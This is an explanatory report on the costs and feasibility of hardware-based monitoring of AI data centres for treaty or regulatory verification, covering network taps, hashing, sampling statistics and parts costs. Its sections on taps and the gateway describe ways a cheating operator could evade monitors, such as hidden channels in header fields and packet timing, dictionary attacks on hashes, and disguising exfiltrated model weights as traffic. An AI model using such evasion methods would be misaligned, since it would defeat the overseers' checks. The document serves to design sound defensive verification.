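# Costs and feasibility of hardware-based compute monitoring for AI governance

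## What is hardware-based compute monitoring, and what is it meant to verify?

Hardware-based compute monitoring is a proposed way to check how organisations use the computing power ("compute") in large AI data centres. An outside party gathers evidence from the machines themselves, or limits what the machines can do, so that it need not trust what a company or government reports about its own computing. The monitoring is meant to verify compliance with domestic regulations or a treaty. These rules could require developers to test every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) for its usefulness in making weapons before they release it widely, or could ban training a model beyond an agreed size. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper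 from the research institute RAND.

### Why check the hardware?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argued that this leaves a large physical and logistical footprint, and that the organisations able to do it are mostly big enough to comply with regulation. But a verifier has to learn what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because a model for designing medicines and one for writing malicious software can need the same chips and differ only in code and data.

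The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives five reasons for focusing verification on compute. Frontier AI requires it, and the computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Chips, unlike files, cannot be copied and sent electronically. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies control the supply, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

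That concentration runs along the whole supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A monitoring scheme that these five companies accepted would therefore cover most of that computing power. But all five are American, so the scheme would not cover the Chinese-owned chips that a treaty with China would also have to include.

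Other methods of verification have drawbacks. Baker and colleagues expect compute to be the resource that a verifier can account for least intrusively, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Testing a company's public AI products would miss everything it runs in private, and a dishonest company might recognise the tests and rig its answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring, whereas monitoring hardware would cover the time between visits.

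### The prover, the verifier and four questions

Research on compute monitoring uses two terms from computer security. The prover operates the data centre and declares what it is used for, and the verifier checks that declaration. In domestic regulation, the prover is a company and the verifier is a government agency. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state that is responsible for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a rival state or an international body.

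The prover and the verifier do not trust each other. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. The prover, in turn, worries that the verifier will learn its secrets. Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. The declaration of use covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the prover needs assurance that the checking equipment cannot leak them. Much of the design work on monitoring devices, and some of their cost, comes from having to satisfy both parties.

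Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into four goals, whose labels have passed into later work.

| Goal | What the verifier must establish | How a prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work happened as described | Claim that a model came from approved training data when it came from other data |
| 1.B | The declared work obeys the rules | Declare a deployment openly and hope nobody notices that it lacked an approval |
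| 2.A | Declared data centres do no other large-scale work | Run a secret training job on chips reported as idle |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | Build a hidden data centre, or pool chips from many small sites |

If all four goals are met, no large-scale violation can have taken place. A rational cheat will target the goal that is verified least well, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Spending on a near-perfect record of activity in declared data centres therefore achieves little if an undeclared one is easy to build. Small violations of several goals could also add up.

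Network devices can help answer only some of the questions. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) is meant to address 1.A and 2.A. It would also supply raw evidence for 1.B, which someone else would have to evaluate, but it does not address 2.B. Finding hidden hardware requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, satellite images and intelligence work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of some 20 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites visible in public sources, and a fuller search would find more. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

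"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold to monitor frontier development without affecting smaller users, and they suggest governments might set it far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. Under the lower threshold, a hidden site with 5,000 chips would break the rules, but satellites might not detect it.

### The layout of an AI data centre

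The cost of monitoring depends on where in the data center the monitoring devices are installed. The basic computing unit is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Several accelerators share a server, and servers are mounted in racks. Manufacturers sell racks in standard blocks called scalable units or pods, and operators add blocks until the cluster is as big as they need.

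Most of the cost figures in this field are based on one such block. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, a research note last updated in April 2026) uses a Supermicro design with 32 servers of eight Nvidia GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in all. The AI company xAI used this design for Colossus 1, a data centre with about 200,000 GPUs, or just under 800 blocks. Other designs are quite different. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 accelerators in a single rack and connects them with copper cable, and a Google pod can hold more than 9,000 TPUs.

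Several networks connect the machines. The compute fabric links accelerators so that thousands of them can work on one model, and it carries huge volumes of intermediate results between them. Servers use the storage fabric to load training data and model weights and to save copies of a model during training. A third network, with much less traffic, brings in users' requests and administrators' commands and sends out the answers. The data centre's edge is where this network's fibres leave the building.

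Engineers call traffic across the edge "north-south" and traffic between machines inside "east-west". If the building has no other connection to the world, every instruction the prover sends in and every result that comes out must cross the edge, which makes it a natural chokepoint for a verifier to monitor. East-west traffic has no equivalent chokepoint. For example, a device on the links between scalable units will miss data that two servers exchange within the same unit. Cankaya adds that there is no standard layout, with some operators running the compute, storage and outward-facing networks on separate equipment and others merging them, so a verifier would have to trace the paths at each site.

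### How the proposals developed

The three competing approaches to hardware-based monitoring are functions in or on the chip, limits on how fast chips can communicate, and recording devices on the network.

Shavit's 2023 proposal was mainly chip-based and modeled on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and since 1970 states have relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency to tell one use from the other. Shavit wanted an equivalent for training runs. Software embedded in each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training (data, settings, intermediate versions), which an inspector could use to confirm that the declared run would have produced those snapshots. Chip-producing countries would track every chip so that no one could build up a secret stock.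 Shavit acknowledged that owners already held hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. On cost, Shavit specified only that it "should be limited".

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered a wider range of mechanisms, including bandwidth limits, which they examined in detail, and chips that report their own location. In their bandwidth example, 128 chips can exchange data with each other at full speed but have only a low-bandwidth connection to anything outside the group. That connection can carry text answers to users but not the data that chips must exchange in a large distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed would need years of research before they could be used.

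In 2025 Baker and colleagues set out six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle meet all four goals. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, either network taps, which intercept data passing between machines, or analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on the chips because a chip that both runs the AI and reports on it involves a trade-off between speed and security. Its maker also usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so the owner may have to replace the chip. Separate devices avoid that problem, and engineers could attach some versions to chips already in use. Harack and colleagues published a third large study that year. Cankaya and colleagues build on all three works and credit the third with the idea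 of a "digital perimeter" that records a cluster's traffic.

Experts disagree widely about whether hardware-based compute monitoring can work between hostile states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported estimates ranging from "total impossibility" to two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach the start of production at scale.

### How researchers express the costs

Because AI chips differ in speed, estimates of the world's total computing power usually count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million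 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that running them takes over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. The total is uncertain and growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million.

H100-equivalents measure computing power, but the cost of a network monitoring device depends on the links and the data they carry. Cankaya observes that connection speeds are not rising in proportion to chips' computing power. A stock of chips that doubles in H100-equivalents may therefore need less than twice the monitoring equipment.

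The cost of monitoring a single site is commonly expressed as a percentage of what the data centre cost. Cankaya sets a target for "hardware and deployment costs" of less than 5% of the cost of the monitored compute, and ideally less than 1%. For example, Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cankaya uses. That is $46,500 for each of its 200,000 GPUs, or about $12 million for each unit of 256 GPUs. Cankaya assumes that land, power supply and cooling make up a third of a data centre's cost, which leaves about $31,000 per GPU for the computing hardware.

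| What the percentage applies to | 1% per GPU | 5% per GPU | 1% per 256-GPU unit | 5% per 256-GPU unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole data centre | $465 | $2,325 | $119,000 | $595,000 |
| Computing hardware only | $310 | $1,550 | $79,000 | $397,000 |

The choice of row matters because Cankaya's target and estimates measure slightly different things. The target refers to "monitored compute", which most naturally means the computing hardware, and it includes deployment. The estimates are percentages of the cost of the whole facility, and they cover only the bill of materials (the price of parts). They exclude installation, staff and development, and also, as Cankaya states, the physical security that would stop a prover from running a cable around the devices. Parts worth 1% of the facility are worth 1.5% of the computing hardware, so on the stricter reading they exceed the 1% ideal even before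 installation costs are added.

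## How does a network tap record what a data centre does?

A network tap sits on a cable and copies or fingerprints the data passing through it. Other machines later interpret the data and decide whether anything breaks a rule, so the tap can stay simple enough for engineers from both sides to inspect.

### From a chatbot's answer to a hash

After the prover has made its declaration, a user's question arrives encrypted. A gateway just inside the building decrypts it and passes it to a server, where the model writes an answer in tokens (words or parts of words). The server sends each token as soon as it is ready. In OpenAI's streaming format, the example Cankaya and colleagues use, each token comes with about 200 bytes of labels and formatting.

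The network carries data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which give its destination and its place in the sequence. The tap captures each packet and separates the payload from the headers. Operators seldom keep headers, and many headers contain random numbers, so if the tap hashed the raw stream, a single lost random number would make the hash impossible to reproduce. To avoid this, the tap can hash only the payload, or someone can store the headers as well. Cankaya estimates that storing the headers would roughly triple the verifier's storage.

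A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, typically 32 bytes long whatever the data's size. Anyone who has the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data, or find different data with the same hash. Once the verifier holds the hash, the prover can no longer pass off more innocent data as the original. The tap adds a timestamp and a digital signature to the hash, then sends all three to a log that the verifier trusts. No text, training data or model weights leave the prover's control.

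The prover stores the originals. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes a year, plus 200 petabytes of hashes on the verifier's side. They deliberately assumed wasteful storage, with one token per packet, one hash per packet and no compression, and better data management could cut both figures by orders of magnitude. A regime would also need a rule for lost files, since the verifier cannot tell whether a prover that fails to produce an original has lost it or is hiding something.

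Perhaps months later, the verifier picks a hash from the log and challenges the prover to account for it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two successive answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. When the verifier challenges that hash, the prover sends both questions, both answers and the positions of the tokens from its records to a secure facility. The facility runs the declared model on the questions again, rebuilds the 150 payloads and hashes them. If the new hash matches the one in the log, the verifier has good evidence that the declared model produced that traffic.

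Both sides have to trust this facility. In the "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the prover controls everything that leaves the building, including any storage devices that staff carry. The verifier therefore learns the result of the test without seeing the data.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the prover had neither the time nor the spare computing power for hidden work. That follows only if the declared work adds up to the cluster's full capacity, because a matching hash cannot show that a chip reported as idle was idle. A tap at the edge more directly makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building.

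### How much traffic should one hash cover?

The parties must agree on how many packets go into each hash. Hashing every packet separately would make the log enormous, but the facility would have to regenerate only a few tokens for each challenge. Putting more packets into each hash would shrink the log but increase the work to re-run for each challenge, up to a month's work if there were only one hash per month.

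Hashing very short stretches of traffic also puts the prover's secrets at risk. Language models typically choose from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could use a dictionary attack, computing all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and looking up each observed hash to read the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with one chip as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner, which could try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, nearly enough to cover every sequence of four tokens. Real text is more predictable than random tokens, and if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each point, the chip could cover sequences of about seven tokens.

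They therefore suggest sending at least 10 tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together. The second option is safer, because a verifier with a good language model might narrow the choice at each point to far fewer than 1,000 tokens. With 10 plausible tokens at each point, the same chip could cover sequences of about 20 tokens, and 10-token messages would no longer protect the prover. Unpredictable details such as precise timestamps would make the messages harder to guess, if the format includes them.

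### Passive taps and active taps

On an optical fibre, a passive tap is a splitter that diverts a fixed share of the light to a second receiver. It has no electronics on the live link, so it adds no meaningful delay and cannot alter the data. However, diverting 10% of the light weakens the signal on the live link by about 0.5 decibels, and imperfections and joints can bring the total loss to nearly 0.8. On one common type of 400-gigabit link, the allowance for all losses, including the cable and connectors, can be as low as 2.7 decibels. Cankaya expects even half a decibel of extra loss to cause measurably more failures across a large fleet, because some links are already close to their limit.

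The diverted light may also be too faint to read. With a weak transmitter, a 10% share of the light is slightly too faint for one sensitive laboratory receiver to detect, so the tap would need a more sensitive detector or an amplifier. Copper cables do not allow passive splitting.

An active tap receives the signal, processes it and sends out a new one. It can therefore delay packets, rewrite their headers and remove signals hidden in the timing or brightness of the light. But it adds delay, and if it fails, the link goes down.

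Active taps suit the edge because traffic there is light and can tolerate some delay. A language model takes roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would hardly notice a small extra wait. A cheating prover would also have to smuggle results out through the edge, so a tap that can clean up traffic is valuable there. However, Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 GPUs could earn about $100,000 a day, and it would stop earning if its only connection failed. Spare equipment would reduce that risk.

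Inside the data centre, accelerators exchange far more data and often have to wait for one another, so passive taps are the better choice. But a tap that stored all the traffic would quickly run out of space. Baker and colleagues consider links that carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only a random sample. An optical circuit switch connects one link at a time to the recording equipment, and the prover cannot predict which. The prover cannot store all this traffic for later challenges either, so the tap might keep the sampled data itself. To make the samples interpretable, the prover would label each transfer with details such as the job, model layer and training step. Even so, Baker and colleagues call it "an unsolved problem" to confirm from tapped data that a cluster ran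 only the declared code.

An alternative is to make the hashes on the computers that do the work, but that slows them down. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and later re-runs samples, with a training overhead of 11% to 36%. Hashing the data as it crosses the network would mean the accelerators don't have to do it, but Xia, Xu and Wang know of no published design that does this for the intermediate results of AI models.

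### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A sender can hide data in packet header fields that it can fill in freely, such as the port number that identifies a connection. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001, for example, transmits one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. An active tap at the edge can prevent this by overwriting these fields, a role known as an active warden, but whoever controls the tap could then use the same fields to send hidden messages of their own.

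Cankaya and colleagues designed their "Secure Gateway Device" to work between two parties in this position. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. On large sites, operators would probably install many smaller gateways instead of one.

The gateway overwrites the free fields with random numbers, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. Neither party can be allowed to choose these numbers alone, so each party's device picks a number and commits to it before either device reveals its number. The gateway combines the two numbers bit by bit, so the result is random as long as one party chose randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so packets do not have to wait for them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information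 that a prover could hide in the gaps between packets.

The verifier's processor then hashes the payloads. Because this processor might leak secrets through its output, an optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every hash, which the prover can check by recomputing it from the original data. The hashes also pass through a timing device that the prover controls, which stops the processor from signalling through the spacing of its messages. Another splitter after that device lets the verifier check that the prover has not altered the hashes. For the warden, both parties watch the cleaned traffic and confirm that it contains the agreed random numbers.

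The parties rely on splitters, whose behaviour depends on simple physics, and on processors that they supply themselves, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. Chips are very hard to vet. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Baker and colleagues had proposed that both parties vet identical, open designs. The prover would scan the devices and take some apart, and the verifier would seal them in enclosures that reveal tampering. The gateway replaces part of that vetting with continuous observation.

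A splitter exposes a leak but does not block it, so the prover might discover the theft of a secret only as it happened. The design also assumes that guards, cameras and inspections have ruled out every other way for data to leave the building. The gateway cannot remove messages that a prover hides in the wording of the model's answers.

### How many records must the verifier check?

The verifier does not have to check every record. Suppose that a share *p* of the records in the log is false, and that the verifier challenges *k* of them at random. Each challenge has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record. The chance that all *k* do so is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which leaves:

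detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the prover cheats at the same rate in a second period and the verifier makes another 3,200 challenges, the prover's chance of escaping detection in both periods is about 0.2%.

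| Share of records that is false | Challenges for a 95% chance of detection | Challenges for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The verifier needs 3,200 challenges whether the log contains a billion hashes or a trillion, provided the same share of them is false, because the formula does not include the total number of records. Checking therefore need not take more effort as traffic grows, as long as each hash still covers the same amount of work. Hashing the traffic and storing the originals do take more resources, because the tap must process every packet and the prover must keep every payload.

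But as traffic grows, a constant share of it amounts to more data, and a cheating prover may need to hide only a little. A secret training run could occupy thousands of chips for months and then send out only the finished model. A one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes that Cankaya and colleagues allow for a year's traffic. If all records were the same size, the verifier would need about 3.8 million random challenges for a 95% chance of finding any part of the model. Challenging unusual transfers first would help, unless the prover had disguised the model as ordinary answers.

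The formula also assumes that the facility recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half of them, 3,200 challenges would give a detection probability of about 80% instead of 96%. The verifier must choose which records to challenge at random, after the hashes are in the log, because a prover who could predict the choice would keep those records accurate.

### What existing devices have shown

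Exchanges and trading firms already use much of this hardware. Traders sometimes try to hide what they are doing, and regulators want complete, precisely timed records, so these firms use taps built around FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Cankaya reports that such taps run at 10 to 400 gigabits a second with negligible delay, and that the German stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, has disclosed using dozens of them. One commercial model, the LDA NeoTap X, captures all the data on a 100-gigabit-a-second link and timestamps it to within 100 trillionths of a second.

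Classified networks provide a second precedent. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. Technicians in a secure facility load the circuit design onto the chip after the factory has made it, so a saboteur at the factory cannot know in advance what to attack.

These products show that devices can capture fast traffic without losing any, separate headers from content, and produce timestamps that regulators accept as evidence. They are weaker evidence that two hostile parties could share a tap. Cankaya says that operation by "mutually distrustful parties" already exists, but in the financial examples it is mainly regulators who distrust traders, and a card for classified networks protects one government or alliance against outsiders. Engineers have tested active wardens at 100 gigabits a second, but Cankaya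 acknowledges that those earlier designs assumed a single party who trusted the device.

The precedents also do not cover AI traffic. An investigator can read a trading record directly, but an AI verifier would hold only hashes and would depend on the prover's original data and an accurate re-run of the model.

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the complete device when they published their design at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They wrote that "empirical validation of the setup is still required", and the only test they reported was a simulation written in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link, which they describe as typical at a data centre's edge, can carry about 2,500 times as much. Xia and colleagues point to a separate 2026 blueprint for verifying AI training that still lists taps that can work at full network speed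 as an open problem.

A first demonstration could use just one server to run a model, one FPGA-based gateway and one server to check the results. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to defeat both the device and the wider monitoring scheme.

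## What does it cost to monitor traffic in and out of a data centre?

For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates that the parts for a full set of edge taps would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the facility's cost. Cankaya calculated this from published processing speeds and component prices, without a working installation to measure, by first working out how much data leaves the building and then how much equipment is needed to hash it.

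### How much data leaves the building?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published how fast its servers run its V3 and R1 language models. Each server has eight GPUs. Some servers process users' prompts (prefill), each taking in about 73,700 tokens a second. Others generate the answers (decoding), each producing about 14,800 tokens a second.

DeepSeek groups its prefill servers in units of four and its decoding servers in units of 18. Cankaya applies that ratio to the standard block of 32 servers (256 GPUs), which gives 6 servers for prefill and 26 for decoding:

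26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 output tokens a second

Each token leaves in its own message. Cankaya's sample message in OpenAI's format is 228 characters long, and Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second (Gb/s)

Incoming prompts add about 1.8 megabytes a second, because a whole prompt needs one wrapper. A cheap 10-gigabit network card could carry all of the block's edge traffic with about 10% of its capacity. A site with 200,000 GPUs contains about 781 of these blocks, so it would send out roughly 600 Gb/s.

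### Is 600 Gb/s realistic?

DeepSeek's figures suggest that Cankaya's token count is somewhat too high. A single prefill unit has four servers and a single decoding unit has 18, but DeepSeek runs many more prefill units than decoding units. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of the company's account, the two models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion over 24 hours in February 2025, using an average of 226.75 servers. At the published speeds, that work would occupy about 95 prefill servers and 131 decoding servers, so about 58% of the servers were decoding, compared with 81% in Cankaya's block. With DeepSeek's split, a block would produce about 274,000 tokens a second and send out 0.55 Gb/s.

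Faster software raises the figure. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server in a test on 96 H100 GPUs, about 50% more than DeepSeek's rate. If Cankaya's 26 decoding servers ran at that speed, the block would send out about 1.2 Gb/s.

The storage estimate by Cankaya and colleagues used rounder numbers, which would give 640 Gb/s for 200,000 GPUs. The two estimates agree closely, but they are not independent, because they share a lead author and rely on the same DeepSeek speeds.

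DeepSeek and the SGLang Team counted tokens, not the bytes that cross a data centre's edge. Cankaya had no concrete data on the typical make-up of edge traffic at AI clusters and suggests that specialists may know it from experience. Cankaya describes 600 Gb/s as a minimum for a site that uses all its chips to answer users, because other communication with the outside world could be less important but much larger. To allow for this, Cankaya applies a safety margin of 100 times, chosen without traffic data, which raises the figure to 60 terabits a second (Tb/s).

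### From traffic to a list of parts

Traffic of 60 Tb/s would fill 150 links of 400 Gb/s each. Cankaya's active tap uses one FPGA per link to process and hash the packets. It also uses two transceivers per link, which are plug-in modules that convert light into electrical signals and back. One transceiver connects to the outside world and the other to the data centre.

| Part | Number | Assumed price each | Total |
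|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| 400-gigabit transceiver | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| **All parts** | | | **$885,000** |

Monitoring the traffic costs about $4.40 per GPU, or about $1,130 for a 256-GPU block that cost around $12 million. Without the hundredfold margin, two FPGAs and four transceivers, together costing $11,800, could handle the traffic.

Cankaya gives the Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range chip, as an example of a suitable FPGA. One hashing circuit can process about 34 Gb/s, so twelve can keep up with a 400 Gb/s link. The twelve circuits use about 13% of the chip's logic, and separating headers from payloads uses another 5% to 10%, for a total of less than a quarter.

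Memory is a tighter constraint than logic. Cankaya and colleagues give 10 milliseconds as an example of how long an active tap might hold packets. On a full 400-gigabit link, 10 milliseconds of traffic is 500 megabytes. DigiKey's product page for one version of the chip, *XCKU15P-2FFVA1156I*, lists about 82 million bits of built-in memory, or roughly 10 megabytes. A tap that held packets for 10 milliseconds would need separate memory chips, which Cankaya and colleagues' $885,000 figure does not include.

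### Why is edge monitoring so cheap?

AI outputs are tiny compared with the computation that produces them. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and each GPU in Cankaya's block averages about 1,500 tokens a second. That is a capacity of roughly 1.3 trillion operations per token, and a token is about four characters of English text.

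The chips also exchange far more data with one another than they send to users. Cankaya calculates that the links joining one block to the rest of the compute fabric can carry 204.8 Tb/s, about 270,000 times the block's estimated edge traffic. None of the data on those links has to leave the building.

A cluster that trains a model may send out even less data, since its main product is a single set of weights. At 600 Gb/s, a one-terabyte model would take about 13 seconds to transfer out of the data centre.

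Even the 600 Gb/s is mostly labels and formatting, which make up about 98% of a 250-byte message if the token's text takes up about four bytes. Putting 10 tokens in each message, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for secrecy, would also cut the traffic by almost 90%.

### Do current prices support the estimate?

Cankaya expects the KU15P to cost about $4,000 in volume and budgets $5,000. Single chips cost more. DigiKey, an electronics distributor, charges $8,556 for the version above, and DigiKey's *XCKU15P-2FFVE1517E* lists a version in a larger package at €8,072 before tax. Electronics Datasheets' *XCKU15P-2FFVA1156E* lists distributors' prices of about $5,250 to $7,400 for a third version. A buyer of 150 chips could probably negotiate a discount, so $5,000 is plausible but not especially cautious. At $8,556 per chip, the total for all parts would rise to about $1.42 million.

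Supply could be a bigger problem than price. DigiKey had no stock of the $8,556 version and listed the manufacturer's standard lead time as 40 weeks. A government that wanted taps within a few months might have to pay more or design them around a different chip.

Cankaya assumes a price of $450 for each transceiver and bases transceiver estimates on retail prices, adjusted for large orders. The part is a 400G-DR4 module rated for links of up to 500 metres, which should be enough for a tap just inside the building. Transceivers make up only 15% of the total, so doubling their price would add $135,000.

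The total cost depends more on the number of devices than on the price of each one. Cankaya's total assumes that every 400-gigabit link is full, but smaller gateways spread across a site would each carry much less than that. If every 256-GPU block had its own gateway, the site would need 782 FPGAs instead of 150 for the same traffic.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would also need more than one processor per link. One FPGA could clean the traffic, and each party could check the result on its own FPGA, with the verifier's also doing the hashing. Each link would then need three FPGAs and about four transceivers. The table shows how these changes would affect the total if the hundredfold traffic margin is kept.

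| Assumption | FPGAs | Transceivers | Cost of parts | Per GPU | Share of $9.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's estimate | 150 | 300 | $0.89 million | $4.40 | 0.01% |
| FPGAs at $8,556 each | 150 | 300 | $1.42 million | $7.10 | 0.015% |
| Three FPGAs on each link | 450 | 600 | $2.52 million | $12.60 | 0.03% |
| One gateway per 256-GPU block | 782 | 1,564 | $4.61 million | $23 | 0.05% |
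| All three changes together | 2,346 | 3,128 | $21.5 million | $107 | 0.23% |

With all three changes, the parts would cost about 24 times Cankaya's estimate. That would still be well below Cankaya's ideal limit of 1% of the cost of the monitored compute, or $93 million if the limit applied to the whole facility.

### How much did Colossus 1 cost?

Cankaya's percentage also depends on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $9.3 billion for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, updated in June 2026, puts the site's cost at $10.5 billion as of February 2025, when it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and at $12.9 billion after the addition of 30,000 newer B200s. For the original 200,000 GPUs, the newer estimate is $52,500 per GPU, or $13.4 million per 256-GPU block, compared with Cankaya's $12 million. Monitoring costs expressed as percentages of the block's cost would therefore fall by about a tenth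 if the newer estimate were used.

Epoch AI calculates these totals by estimating how much power a site's computing equipment uses and multiplying that by $38 billion per gigawatt. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion pays for the building, land and utilities. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every type of chip and cautions that real costs vary significantly with the hardware, the negotiated price and the local labour market.

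At Epoch AI's rate, the computing hardware alone would cost about $7.2 billion for the 200,000 GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion as of March 2025. The $885,000 in parts is about 0.013% of that $7 billion. Even if the whole facility's true cost were half of $9.3 billion, the share would be only 0.02%.

### What the $885,000 leaves out

The $885,000 is a partial bill of materials. It covers FPGAs and transceivers but not circuit boards, memory, power supplies or enclosures. Cankaya says the taps would also need a few network switches but doesn't price them. Elsewhere in the note, Cankaya estimates that the processing and optical hardware for each tap would cost less than $10,000, which puts the total for 150 taps at less than $1.5 million.

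Storage could cost far more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives for the prover's copy of a year's traffic would cost about €22.5 million for 100,000 GPUs, based on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each. For 200,000 GPUs, the drives would cost €45 million, more than 50 times as much as the parts for the taps. These figures exclude the hundredfold traffic margin, but they are based on deliberately wasteful storage assumptions.

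## What does it cost to monitor traffic inside a data centre?

Monitoring traffic between the machines costs far more than monitoring the edge, because the machines exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. For a 256-GPU unit costing about $12 million, Cankaya estimates that sampling the compute fabric would take about $25,000 in parts, or 0.2% of the unit's cost. The parts for monitoring the storage fabric total $35,000 to $60,000. Both figures rise if the existing optical equipment is unsuitable for splitters. Nobody has published a cost for tapping the copper links inside racks.

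A verifier may be able to avoid some of this work. For accelerators that only answer users, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests drawing the monitored boundary around groups of a few hundred. The heaviest traffic then stays inside each group, and a tap on the group's outward-facing network records the questions and answers. Training is harder to divide because tens or hundreds of these groups have to share gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that they calculate at each step. The verifier must either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or monitor the links between groups.

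### Why not record everything?

In Cankaya's example, 256 links connect a unit's compute fabric to other units. Each carries up to 400 gigabits a second (Gb/s) in each direction:

256 × 400 × 2 = 204,800 Gb/s = 204.8 terabits a second (Tb/s)

Cankaya reaches the same total by multiplying eight switches by 64 ports each and 400 Gb/s per port, but counts 256 links when estimating the cost. The 512 ports and 256 links are consistent if the total includes traffic in both directions on each link.

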